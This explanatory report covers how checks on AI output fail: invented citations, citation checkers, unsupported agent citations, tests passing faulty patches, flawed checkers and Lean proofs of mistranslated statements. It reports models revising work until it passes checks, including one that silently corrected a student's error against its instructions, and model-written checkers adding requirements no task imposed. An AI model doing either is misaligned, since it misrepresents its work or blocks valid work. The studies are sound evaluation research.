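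The organisers of ACL 2026, a language technology conference, checked papers they had already accepted. They found references to non-existent work in more than 100 and rejected those papers after experts confirmed the faults. The authors have to resubmit them through the normal process.

NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, learned of the problem after its 2025 meeting, when an outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 accepted papers. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes the NeurIPS board as saying it was "actively monitoring developments" and criticises the board for not deciding what to do about the papers. For 2026, NeurIPS introduced automated checks and passed flagged references to human reviewers, according to Tong and colleagues. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook lets the organisers revoke a paper's publication for violations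 of their code of ethics.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, penalises the authors. The chair of its computer science section, Thomas Dietterich, announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits clear evidence of unchecked model output, such as invented references. After the ban, as FlowingData (2026) reports, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the evidence must be "incontrovertible".

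EMNLP, another language technology conference, has the company GPTZero check every reference in every submission. One reference that nobody can verify may get a paper rejected, and its authors may be barred from submitting to the conference in 2026 or 2027. A false alarm can therefore harm authors unless a person investigates it.

### Five tools and their false alarms

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found 33 faulty, some because the source didn't exist and others because details were wrong. The last column is calculated from their counts.

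| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Share of flagged references that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it flagged half of the real ones. The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues has 39 references. If all 39 were real, RefChecker would flag about 20 of them at the same rate.

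Many false alarms come from limited database coverage. A lookup returns the same empty result whether the source doesn't exist or is just missing from the database. Books, websites, reports and older papers are often missing from databases. ICLR's program flagged papers with foreign titles that the authors had translated into English, because the databases listed only the original titles.

Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers by title matching and confirmed an invented reference in only 295. They found one in 5.5% of the papers with one flagged reference, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more. Matching errors and database gaps seldom affect many references in the same paper, so papers with more flags were more likely to contain an invented reference. In the computing education audit, the researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references as invented, though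 they counted only clear cases.

Coverage doesn't explain the differences between the five tools, however. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, although it searches only three databases, all strongest in computing and related fields. Hallucinator searches at least nine and raised 28. Some tools misread references in PDF files, and a tool that compares more details has more chances to find a harmless difference. The test used only three documents, one of which supplied 65 of the references, so the ranking could easily change in another test.

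A checker can avoid many false alarms by not treating missing information as a contradiction. Tong and colleagues' checker, CiteAnchor, first determines whether a reference is to a paper, a book or a web page, then searches sources suited to that type. If a catalogue record has no year, CiteAnchor doesn't count the year in the reference as wrong. It also allows for differences between a preprint and the published version.

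On 3,356 references from real papers, CiteAnchor caught 378 of 467 faulty ones and flagged 54 of 2,889 real ones. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one reference, on average, in a paper with 39 real references. When Tong and colleagues replaced CiteAnchor's separate steps with a single model judgement on the same evidence, its F1 score fell by 19.8 points.

In an earlier test on the same references, run by the developers of a competing checker, GPTZero's detector caught 338 of the faulty ones but also flagged 1,358 of the real ones. GPTZero may have improved its detector since, but the result still gives EMNLP's organisers good reason to verify flagged references themselves.

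Li and colleagues add a third verdict, "potential", for references that the evidence can't confirm or rule out, such as those that use nicknames or point to sources outside academic databases. Their checker caught 97.1% of 957 invented references from rejected submissions, but that set contained no real references, so the test couldn't measure how often the checker wrongly flags them.

A careful lookup can find no errors in a reference and still not show whether the source supports the claim it is cited for. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of how a language model adopts false claims, includes a RefChecker audit of its own first 26 references. The tool found no errors and gave 19 warnings, all for harmless differences such as a preprint cited in place of the published version. The paper states that this doesn't establish that every source supports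 every nearby claim.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role on 130 research questions. For each citation, a program checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

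| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the 11 commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim, depending on the model. A checker that tested only whether links worked and pages were on topic would pass 93.7% of GPT-5.4's citations, but at most about half of those would support the claim.

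The models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better. The test of support is also strict, since a citation fails if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. Many of the unsupported claims may therefore still be true. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have none, so some failures may involve sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover.

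Searching more made support worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: on the topic | GPT-5.4: supports | Claude Opus 4.6: on the topic | Claude Opus 4.6: supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
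| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points between 2 and 150 calls, while the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. A checker that tested only links or topics would have missed almost all of this decline.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this from three research systems in which agents pass information to one another. When an agent summarised one document at a time, 0.9% of its sentences were faulty in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third, AI-Q, the agent summarised all the documents from a search together, and 62.0% of its sentences were faulty. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not be the only cause.

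In AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of these were statements unsupported by the material it had received. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of a sentence's sources. Simple changes, such as telling this agent not to use uncited information, raised the share of supported claims by 5 percentage points.

A real paper can contradict the claim it is cited for. *MagTrace* (2026) tests whether language models can report the magnetic properties of materials and cite papers for them. When a model answered from memory, 21 of the 122 real papers with an abstract (17%) contradicted the claim. The share was 5% with a single search and 7% with a full research agent.

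### Web addresses that never existed

A test of whether a cited page supports a claim can mislead if it assumes that the page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more than 220,000 web addresses that models had cited. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Some real pages were never archived, so this method can mistake a dead page for an invented one.

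Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the web addresses given for one set of questions didn't work, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent apparently invented the most, at 13.3%. OpenAI's research agent apparently invented only 3.5%, although 10.1% of its addresses didn't work. Most of its dead links were to real pages that had since disappeared.

Suppose an agent cites 1,000 pages, of which 133 never existed, and 80% of the other 867 support the claims they are cited for. A test that skips missing pages would give a support rate of 80%, but only 694 of the 1,000 citations, or 69%, have support. Rao and colleagues say that existing tests of support overstate reliability for this reason, and that one of them, CiteGuard, gives no warning when the address is invented.

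Their own tool, urlhealth, lets a model test its links and replace bad ones before it finishes an answer. With it, the share of links known to be dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't determine whether another 10% to 20% of the links worked, often because the website blocked automated visits. The experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model could replace an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim, and urlhealth would pass it.

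### Checkers that read the source

To test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, a checker has to obtain the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence. It can fail at any of these steps.

*RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that opens the cited paper and shows the user the passages that bear on the claim. The tool found a full text for 571 of 992 references (57.6%), with the lowest rates in medicine and biology. In a separate check, 93% of the files it downloaded were the right paper. Together, these figures suggest that it had the right full text for about 54% of the references, and even a perfect judge couldn't check the rest against their full text.

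Finding the supporting passage is also difficult, even when the checker already has the right paper. In tests by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, no search method placed that passage among its first ten results more than 55% of the time.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is less reliable than comparing titles. Rao and colleagues report that SemanticCite, a checker that reads the full text, classified support correctly 84% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues used an automated judge that agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Its task was harder because it also had to identify the type of mistake, and the human annotators often disagreed at first.

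Two judges can also give different error rates for the same citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests models on unsolved biomedical questions and has two language models judge whether each cited paper supports the claim. One judge found that 15.9% of the real citations were to the wrong paper, and the other found 10.6%. Both read only titles and abstracts, which often leave out the detail a claim depends on. For DeepSeek-V4, the first judge rated 41.2% of the citations as fully supported and 45.8% as partly supported. How a checker treats partial support can therefore change its results more than the choice of judge.

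*AtomCite* (2026) counts partial support as an error, but also tries to repair the citation. Its checker handles references to particular pages of a long document. If the cited page doesn't support a claim, the checker searches the neighbouring pages. It corrects the page number if one of them supports the claim, and removes the claim if it finds no support anywhere.

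## Program tests that pass faulty code

Computer code is easier to check than a citation, because a checker can run the code but has to interpret the cited source. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. Whoever writes the tests chooses the inputs and works out the expected outputs, ideally from a specification, which defines correct behavior for that program.

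Suppose that the Marlow Bay library charges 20 cents for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of $5. A model writes a function that takes the number of days and returns the fee in cents:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 30:
        return 500
    return 20 * days
```

| Days late | Expected fee | Output | Among the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, passes |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | Yes, passes |
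| 40 | 500 | 500 | Yes, passes |
| 28 | 500 | 560 | No, would fail |

The fee reaches the maximum after 25 days, but the function applies the maximum only from day 31. Readers therefore pay too much for a book that is 26 to 30 days late. The three tests run every line of the function, so a tool that measures which lines the tests reach would find no gap.

Passing the tests shows that the function returns 0, 200 and 500 for 0, 10 and 40 days. Those fees are right only if the tests' expected values are right, and the function could still return a wrong fee for any other number of days. A proof could cover every number of days, as a later section explains.

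The wrong fee is an in-scope miss, because a fourth test at 28 days would catch it. Other faults are out of scope no matter how many inputs the tests cover. For example, the library's software may already keep the 20 cents and the $5 in a settings file that the function ignores. When the library raises its fees, someone will change the file, but the function will still charge the old fees.

### Inputs that nobody tried

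EvalPlus showed in 2023 how many bugs a few inputs can miss by adding about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and a similar benchmark. More recent audits mostly concern SWE-bench, in which a model must fix a reported problem, or issue, in an open-source Python project. The model's change to the code, called a patch, counts as a solution if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these issues that human reviewers screened for unfair tests.

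Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 passing patches from three coding tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When the researchers ran each project's whole test suite, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix. In these tests, 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the fix, and the whole test suite had caught only 45 of them.

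One issue concerned SymPy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point crashed with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. A tool's patch stopped the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but SymPy would now accept a point that had an imaginary coordinate, and the new test tried to create one.

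A difference from the developers' fix may be harmless. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. At that rate, about 74 of the 260 would be wrong. Adding the 23 patches that only the whole test suite had caught gives 97, or 11% of the 877. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the total would be about 31%.

In a larger audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

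The researchers built the stricter tests in two stages. They first had a model write tests for each issue and add more wherever relevant lines of code had not run. These tests rejected at least one previously passing patch for 198 of the 500 issues. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches and, for each one that still passed, a test to reject it. This second stage raised the number of issues with a rejected patch to 251. It can find errors like the one in the late fee, where the tests run the faulty line but never with an input that exposes it.

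Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. One issue was a request for a new way of passing a password to a database program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of password to text. The new test used a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a developer could argue that the new test adds a requirement.

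Model-written tests have a further weakness, because a model that misreads the issue can repeat the mistake in both the patch and its tests. FacTool's model-written tests failed in a similar way when its alternative solutions all shared a bug. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an experiment with 449 issues. Among patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

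### Qualities that no test expresses

The maintainers of an open-source project look at more than its tests when they decide which changes to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. (PRs are pull requests, or proposed changes, and METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.) The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

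Reviewers vary, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% approval became 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

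The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor. Better tests could have caught many faults of the first two kinds. Poor code quality, such as wordiness or disregard for the project's conventions, was outside the tests' scope. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Newer models may also do better.

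An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows more clearly which faults the tests could detect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the developers' tests.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
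| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but it was little evidence about anything else. The percentages are rough because only four changes passed. Reviewers estimated that those four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each.

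Tests of ordinary use can also miss security flaws. A program that imports documents may handle every normal archive correctly and still let a specially made archive write files outside its folder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 450 coding tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described only what the software should do. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs passed the functional tests, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure in only 25.1% of tasks.

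The security tests in this benchmark also ran the code, but they sent it an attack. Running code can therefore reveal vulnerabilities if someone writes tests for them. A checker with only those tests would miss code that doesn't work, since a program that does nothing passes all of them. The researchers chose difficult tasks where a known vulnerability was possible, so the share of insecure code in everyday projects is probably lower. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a simpler flaw, in which agents wrote passwords or signing keys directly into the code. The login code around them often worked correctly.

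Poor structure may cause no trouble until someone changes the program. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, tested 23 combinations of model and software on 21 small C++ projects. In one project, the model had to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it worked for several number types. Seventeen of the 23 combinations wrote a separate copy for each type, although C++ allows one general version. The copies add correctly, but each new type will need another copy.

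Across all the projects, 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed every functional test but failed a check of the code's structure. Some of these checks search the code for specific text, so they depend on the researchers foreseeing how a model might take a shortcut.

### Bugs that passing chip tests missed

Chip designers test their designs in simulation before the chips are made. A program called a scoreboard compares the simulated outputs with the predictions of a reference model, a separate program that imitates the chip. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) searched four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, for bugs that such tests miss.

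They used a language model to insert 564 small bugs into the components. Of these, 241 passed every test. The researchers removed duplicates, bugs that didn't change the chip's behaviour or never came into play during the tests, and cases that their tools couldn't analyse. That left 68 bugs, which they searched for in three steps:

- Claude Opus 5.5 read the component's documentation and a record of every signal during the passing tests, including signals inside the component. Without seeing the design's code, it listed behaviour that seemed to contradict the documentation.
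- A second model call turned each item on the list into a precise rule about the signals.
- A formal verification tool searched for any sequence of inputs that would break the rule.

The researchers counted a bug as confirmed only if the faulty design could break a rule and the tool proved that the original design never could. They confirmed 41 of the 68. For 36 of these, they also produced a new test in which the scoreboard reported a pass while the design broke the rule.

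The method found bugs that the scoreboard missed because it used a different source of truth, the documentation, and different evidence, the signal record. One component produces regular electrical pulses, and its scoreboard skips any pulse whose period, the time from one pulse to the next, differs from the prediction. A bug that changes the period therefore removes the affected pulses from the comparison, and running more tests with the same scoreboard would not help. Comparing the period in the signal record with the correct one in the documentation can reveal the bug. Similarly, the scoreboard for a component that exchanges data with other chips compares the bytes sent and received but does not check some of the timing that the documentation prescribes.

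The model's rules were much less useful when it wrote them from the documentation alone, without the signal records or the list of suspicious behaviour. They caught only 11 of the 68 bugs. These rules were plausible but general, whereas a signal record could point the model to what had gone wrong.

Of the 167 rules that reached the formal tool, 86 were themselves faulty, since they failed on the original design, which had no inserted bugs. The researchers could discard these automatically because they had inserted the bugs themselves and still had the original. On a real project, an engineer would have to investigate each failed rule to find out whether the design or the rule was wrong.

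Many of the faulty rules followed the documentation correctly. According to the documentation for a pattern-generating component, switching off a channel resets its outputs, but the design lets the channel finish its pattern first. This contradiction accounts for all 31 faulty rules for that component. If the documentation is out of date, a checker that follows it will reject a chip that works as its designers intended.

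### Checkers that reject valid solutions

A checker can also enforce a requirement that appears in no document. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write programs to judge any proposed solution to each of 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug. Each model received the same instructions and working environment as an agent doing the task. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, of which 1,566 were valid.

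| Model that wrote the checkers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |
| None (a checker that always rejects) | 0% | 100% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. A high rejection rate proves little by itself, as the last row shows. In detailed records for nine of the models, checkers that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections.

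Yin and colleagues traced the fault in 16 checkers by GPT-6 Astra to "unjustified checks", or conditions that the task doesn't impose. In a credit card task, the checker's list of permitted tools left out a read-only tool for looking up a customer's past disputes, although the bank's rules allowed it. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that tool. Another checker had to count the office items in an order, but its keyword list didn't include headphones, so it also rejected nine valid solutions.

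The models had tested their checkers before submitting them. In eight of the 16 cases, they had tried only solutions that happened to satisfy the unjustified condition. In the other eight, they submitted a checker that had never accepted a valid solution in their tests. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each fault is.

People also write unjustified checks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject working code because they enforce details the instructions never mention. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. A benchmark can therefore be both too strict and too lenient, and adding tests would fix only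 the leniency.

### Adding checks without a specification

If a program must pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of accepted programs or leave it unchanged. The programs it removes may be faulty, or they may just differ from what the test writer expected. Only a specification can distinguish the two cases. For example, the library's rule about late fees doesn't specify what the function should return for a book that comes back two days early. One programmer might return 0 and another might report an error. A test that requires 0 rejects the second function, even though that function breaks no rule.

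False alarms also add up. If a checker has 20 conditions and each independently rejects 2% of valid solutions, the checker accepts only about 67% of valid solutions (0.98²⁰).

Test authors often fill gaps in a specification by copying the behaviour of a known good solution. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 issues depended on details of the developers' fix, even though they had tried to remove such details automatically. They corrected those tests by hand. Leaving out the 53 issues lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total, so most rejections don't depend on the corrected tests.

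Testing a checker on different kinds of valid solutions can expose unjustified conditions. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates this using answers already labelled right or wrong. A language model examines the checker's mistakes, works out whether each came from a loophole that lets wrong answers pass or a condition that is too strict, and proposes changes. On a benchmark of multi-step function calls, this raised the F1 score of checks written by GPT-5.4 from 30.1% to 85.1%. But on answers from a different model, the revised checks scored 49.7%, no better than the originals. The method also depends on the labels being correct.

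The people who maintain the code have to specify qualities such as readability. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, for which maintainers wrote the conditions for merging a change to their own projects. Each maintainer also wrote a deliberately poor solution, to see whether it would pass, and an unusual but valid one, to see whether it would fail.

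In one task, models had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, and the benchmark counts this as a reason to reject the code. Another maintainer might have accepted it, since maintainers in METR's review rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged.

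## Proof checkers that prove the wrong statement

A proof can cover every number of days in the late-fee example, not just the three that the tests tried. A proof checker is a program that reads a theorem in a formal language, along with a proof, and accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the library's rule takes one line:

```lean
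theorem fee_correct (days : Nat) : lateFee days = min (20 * days) 500
```

This means that for any whole number of days, the function returns 20 cents a day or $5, whichever is less. Nobody can prove this for the faulty function, which returns 560 cents for 28 days. If a programmer corrects the function so that the maximum applies from day 26, the proof needs only two cases to cover infinitely many inputs. For up to 25 days, 20 × days is at most 500, and the function returns that product. From day 26, the product is at least 520, so the fee should be 500, which the function returns.

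An invalid proof is very hard to get past the checker. Language models now write many of the proofs, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the models write nonsense, because a small, carefully verified program called the kernel rejects any invalid proof. The kernel could itself have a bug, but developers have written several kernels independently, and a presentation from Lean (2026) points out that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

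Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow the proof, only to check the formal version of that sentence and the definitions it uses.

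Lean can't do this last check, because it has no access to what the author meant. For example, the faulty late-fee function does charge 20 cents a day for the first 25 days. Lean would accept a proof of that, and readers would still pay too much on day 28.

### A dropped condition

Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture, long one of the best-known problems in number theory, is that they never run out. However large a number *N* you choose, there is a pair above it:

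```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, p > N ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

Suppose a language model leaves out `p > N` when it translates the conjecture into Lean. The theorem then has a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof sets *p* to 3, and Lean confirms that 3 and 5 are prime. The theorem no longer depends on *N*, so it states only that at least one pair of twin primes exists. Lean is right to accept the proof, but anyone who reads only the theorem's name will think the twin prime conjecture has been proved.

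Some dropped conditions are easier to notice because they make the theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example that every continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded set of numbers) reaches a maximum. If the translation doesn't require the set to contain at least one number, the theorem is false for the empty set. Attempts to prove it will fail, which may lead someone to recheck the statement. When a wrong statement is still provable, there is no failed proof to prompt a recheck, and other proofs may build on it.

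A reader also has to know how Lean's library defines its terms. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem that a set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The Lean translation didn't require every matrix in the set to have an inverse. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

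### Checking ordinary reasoning step by step

Lean can check a solution written in ordinary language if a language model translates it first. In the system built by Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem for each step, with the situation before the step as the assumption and the result of the step as the conclusion. A second model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them. Each step ends in one of four states:

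- it needs no check, for example because it only repeats something;
- GPT-4o failed to write it in Lean;
- Lean accepted a proof;
- the theorem is valid Lean, but the second model found no proof.

The second model proved 81.2% of 30,809 theorems taken from solutions to 500 problems. An unproved step may still be correct, because the translation may be wrong or the second model too weak to prove it, so Safe doesn't reject a solution for one unproved step. Instead, a small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score, and Safe combines this with another model's rating to choose the best of five solutions.

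On 500 high school problems, Llama 3.1 got 49.1% right with one attempt and 60.0% when Safe chose among five attempts. Choosing by the other model's rating alone gave 58.1%, so the Lean checks added about 2 points.

Safe uses Lean to check the proofs, but it has no comparable check on the theorems that GPT-4o writes. Suppose a solution goes from *x*² = 4 to *x* = 2 and forgets −2. A model could translate this step in several ways:

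| Theorem | Provable? |
|---|---|
| If *x*² = 4, then *x* = 2 | No, because *x* could be −2 |
| If *x*² = 4 and *x* > 0, then *x* = 2 | Yes |
| If *x* = 2, then *x*² = 4 | Yes |

Only the first theorem expresses the step. With either of the others, Lean accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement, and the error goes undetected. The translation is a form of claim extraction, so the undetected error is an in-scope miss.

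Mistranslations are more common when the original step is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such a statement as meaningless, so the model kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. The model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

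*FaithSieve* (2026) adds a separate check of the translation. A language model scores whether the theorem has the same objects and direction as the original step, and whether it keeps assumptions and conclusions in their places. This could catch the second and third theorems in the table, but the verdict again depends on a language model.

### How often translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled in Lean and two language models each scored its match to the original at least 9 out of 10. An expert confirmed that 67 of 70 translations that passed this test were faithful. People or other models then reviewed the translations that compiled but failed the test.

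| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Real errors among those that compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

With tools, GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, and at least 54 of them (27%) had the wrong meaning. Much of this came from letting the model see Lean's error messages and try again. With only that tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the test of meaning also rose, from 9 to 76. As in LeanSide, a model that revises a statement until it compiles may change the statement's meaning.

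The two newer models made far fewer mistakes. Most of their rejected translations were either faithful but misread by the judge, GPT-5.2, or based on faulty or ambiguous textbook statements. The true error rates could be higher than the table shows, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own rejected ones. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Since textbook statements are nearly all true, the test barely measures how well these models translate a false step.

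Some translations can't be called right or wrong, because the original wording has several reasonable readings and the translation fits only some of them. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives these cases a separate label, "not decidable".

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

In an October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

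The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that crash them. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the four-part guarantee.

| What a proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| One test program and the library code that it runs | Functions that the test program never calls |
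| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Compiled code on a model of a RISC-V processor with Linux | Other processors, and any way in which a real machine differs from the model |
| A normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether the output is right |

(An assertion is a check that programmers build into the code to stop it if something has gone wrong.)

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Because the proofs concern the compiled code, they also cover mistakes that the compiler introduced. But the theorem requires only that the image library never crash, so a library that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy it.

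Other projects have found errors in the statements themselves. The company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics behind its system VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a mistake in the "trusted base", the part that people have to check because the proofs take it for granted. The mistake made one theorem weaker than the claim in the company's paper, and Lean could not have flagged it because the weaker theorem was also true. It did no harm, because Claude had proved the stronger version anyway. Succinct found most such problems only after building a tool that made the statements easier for people to review. The project also uncovered a real bug in VEIL.

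### Financial claims and fixed records

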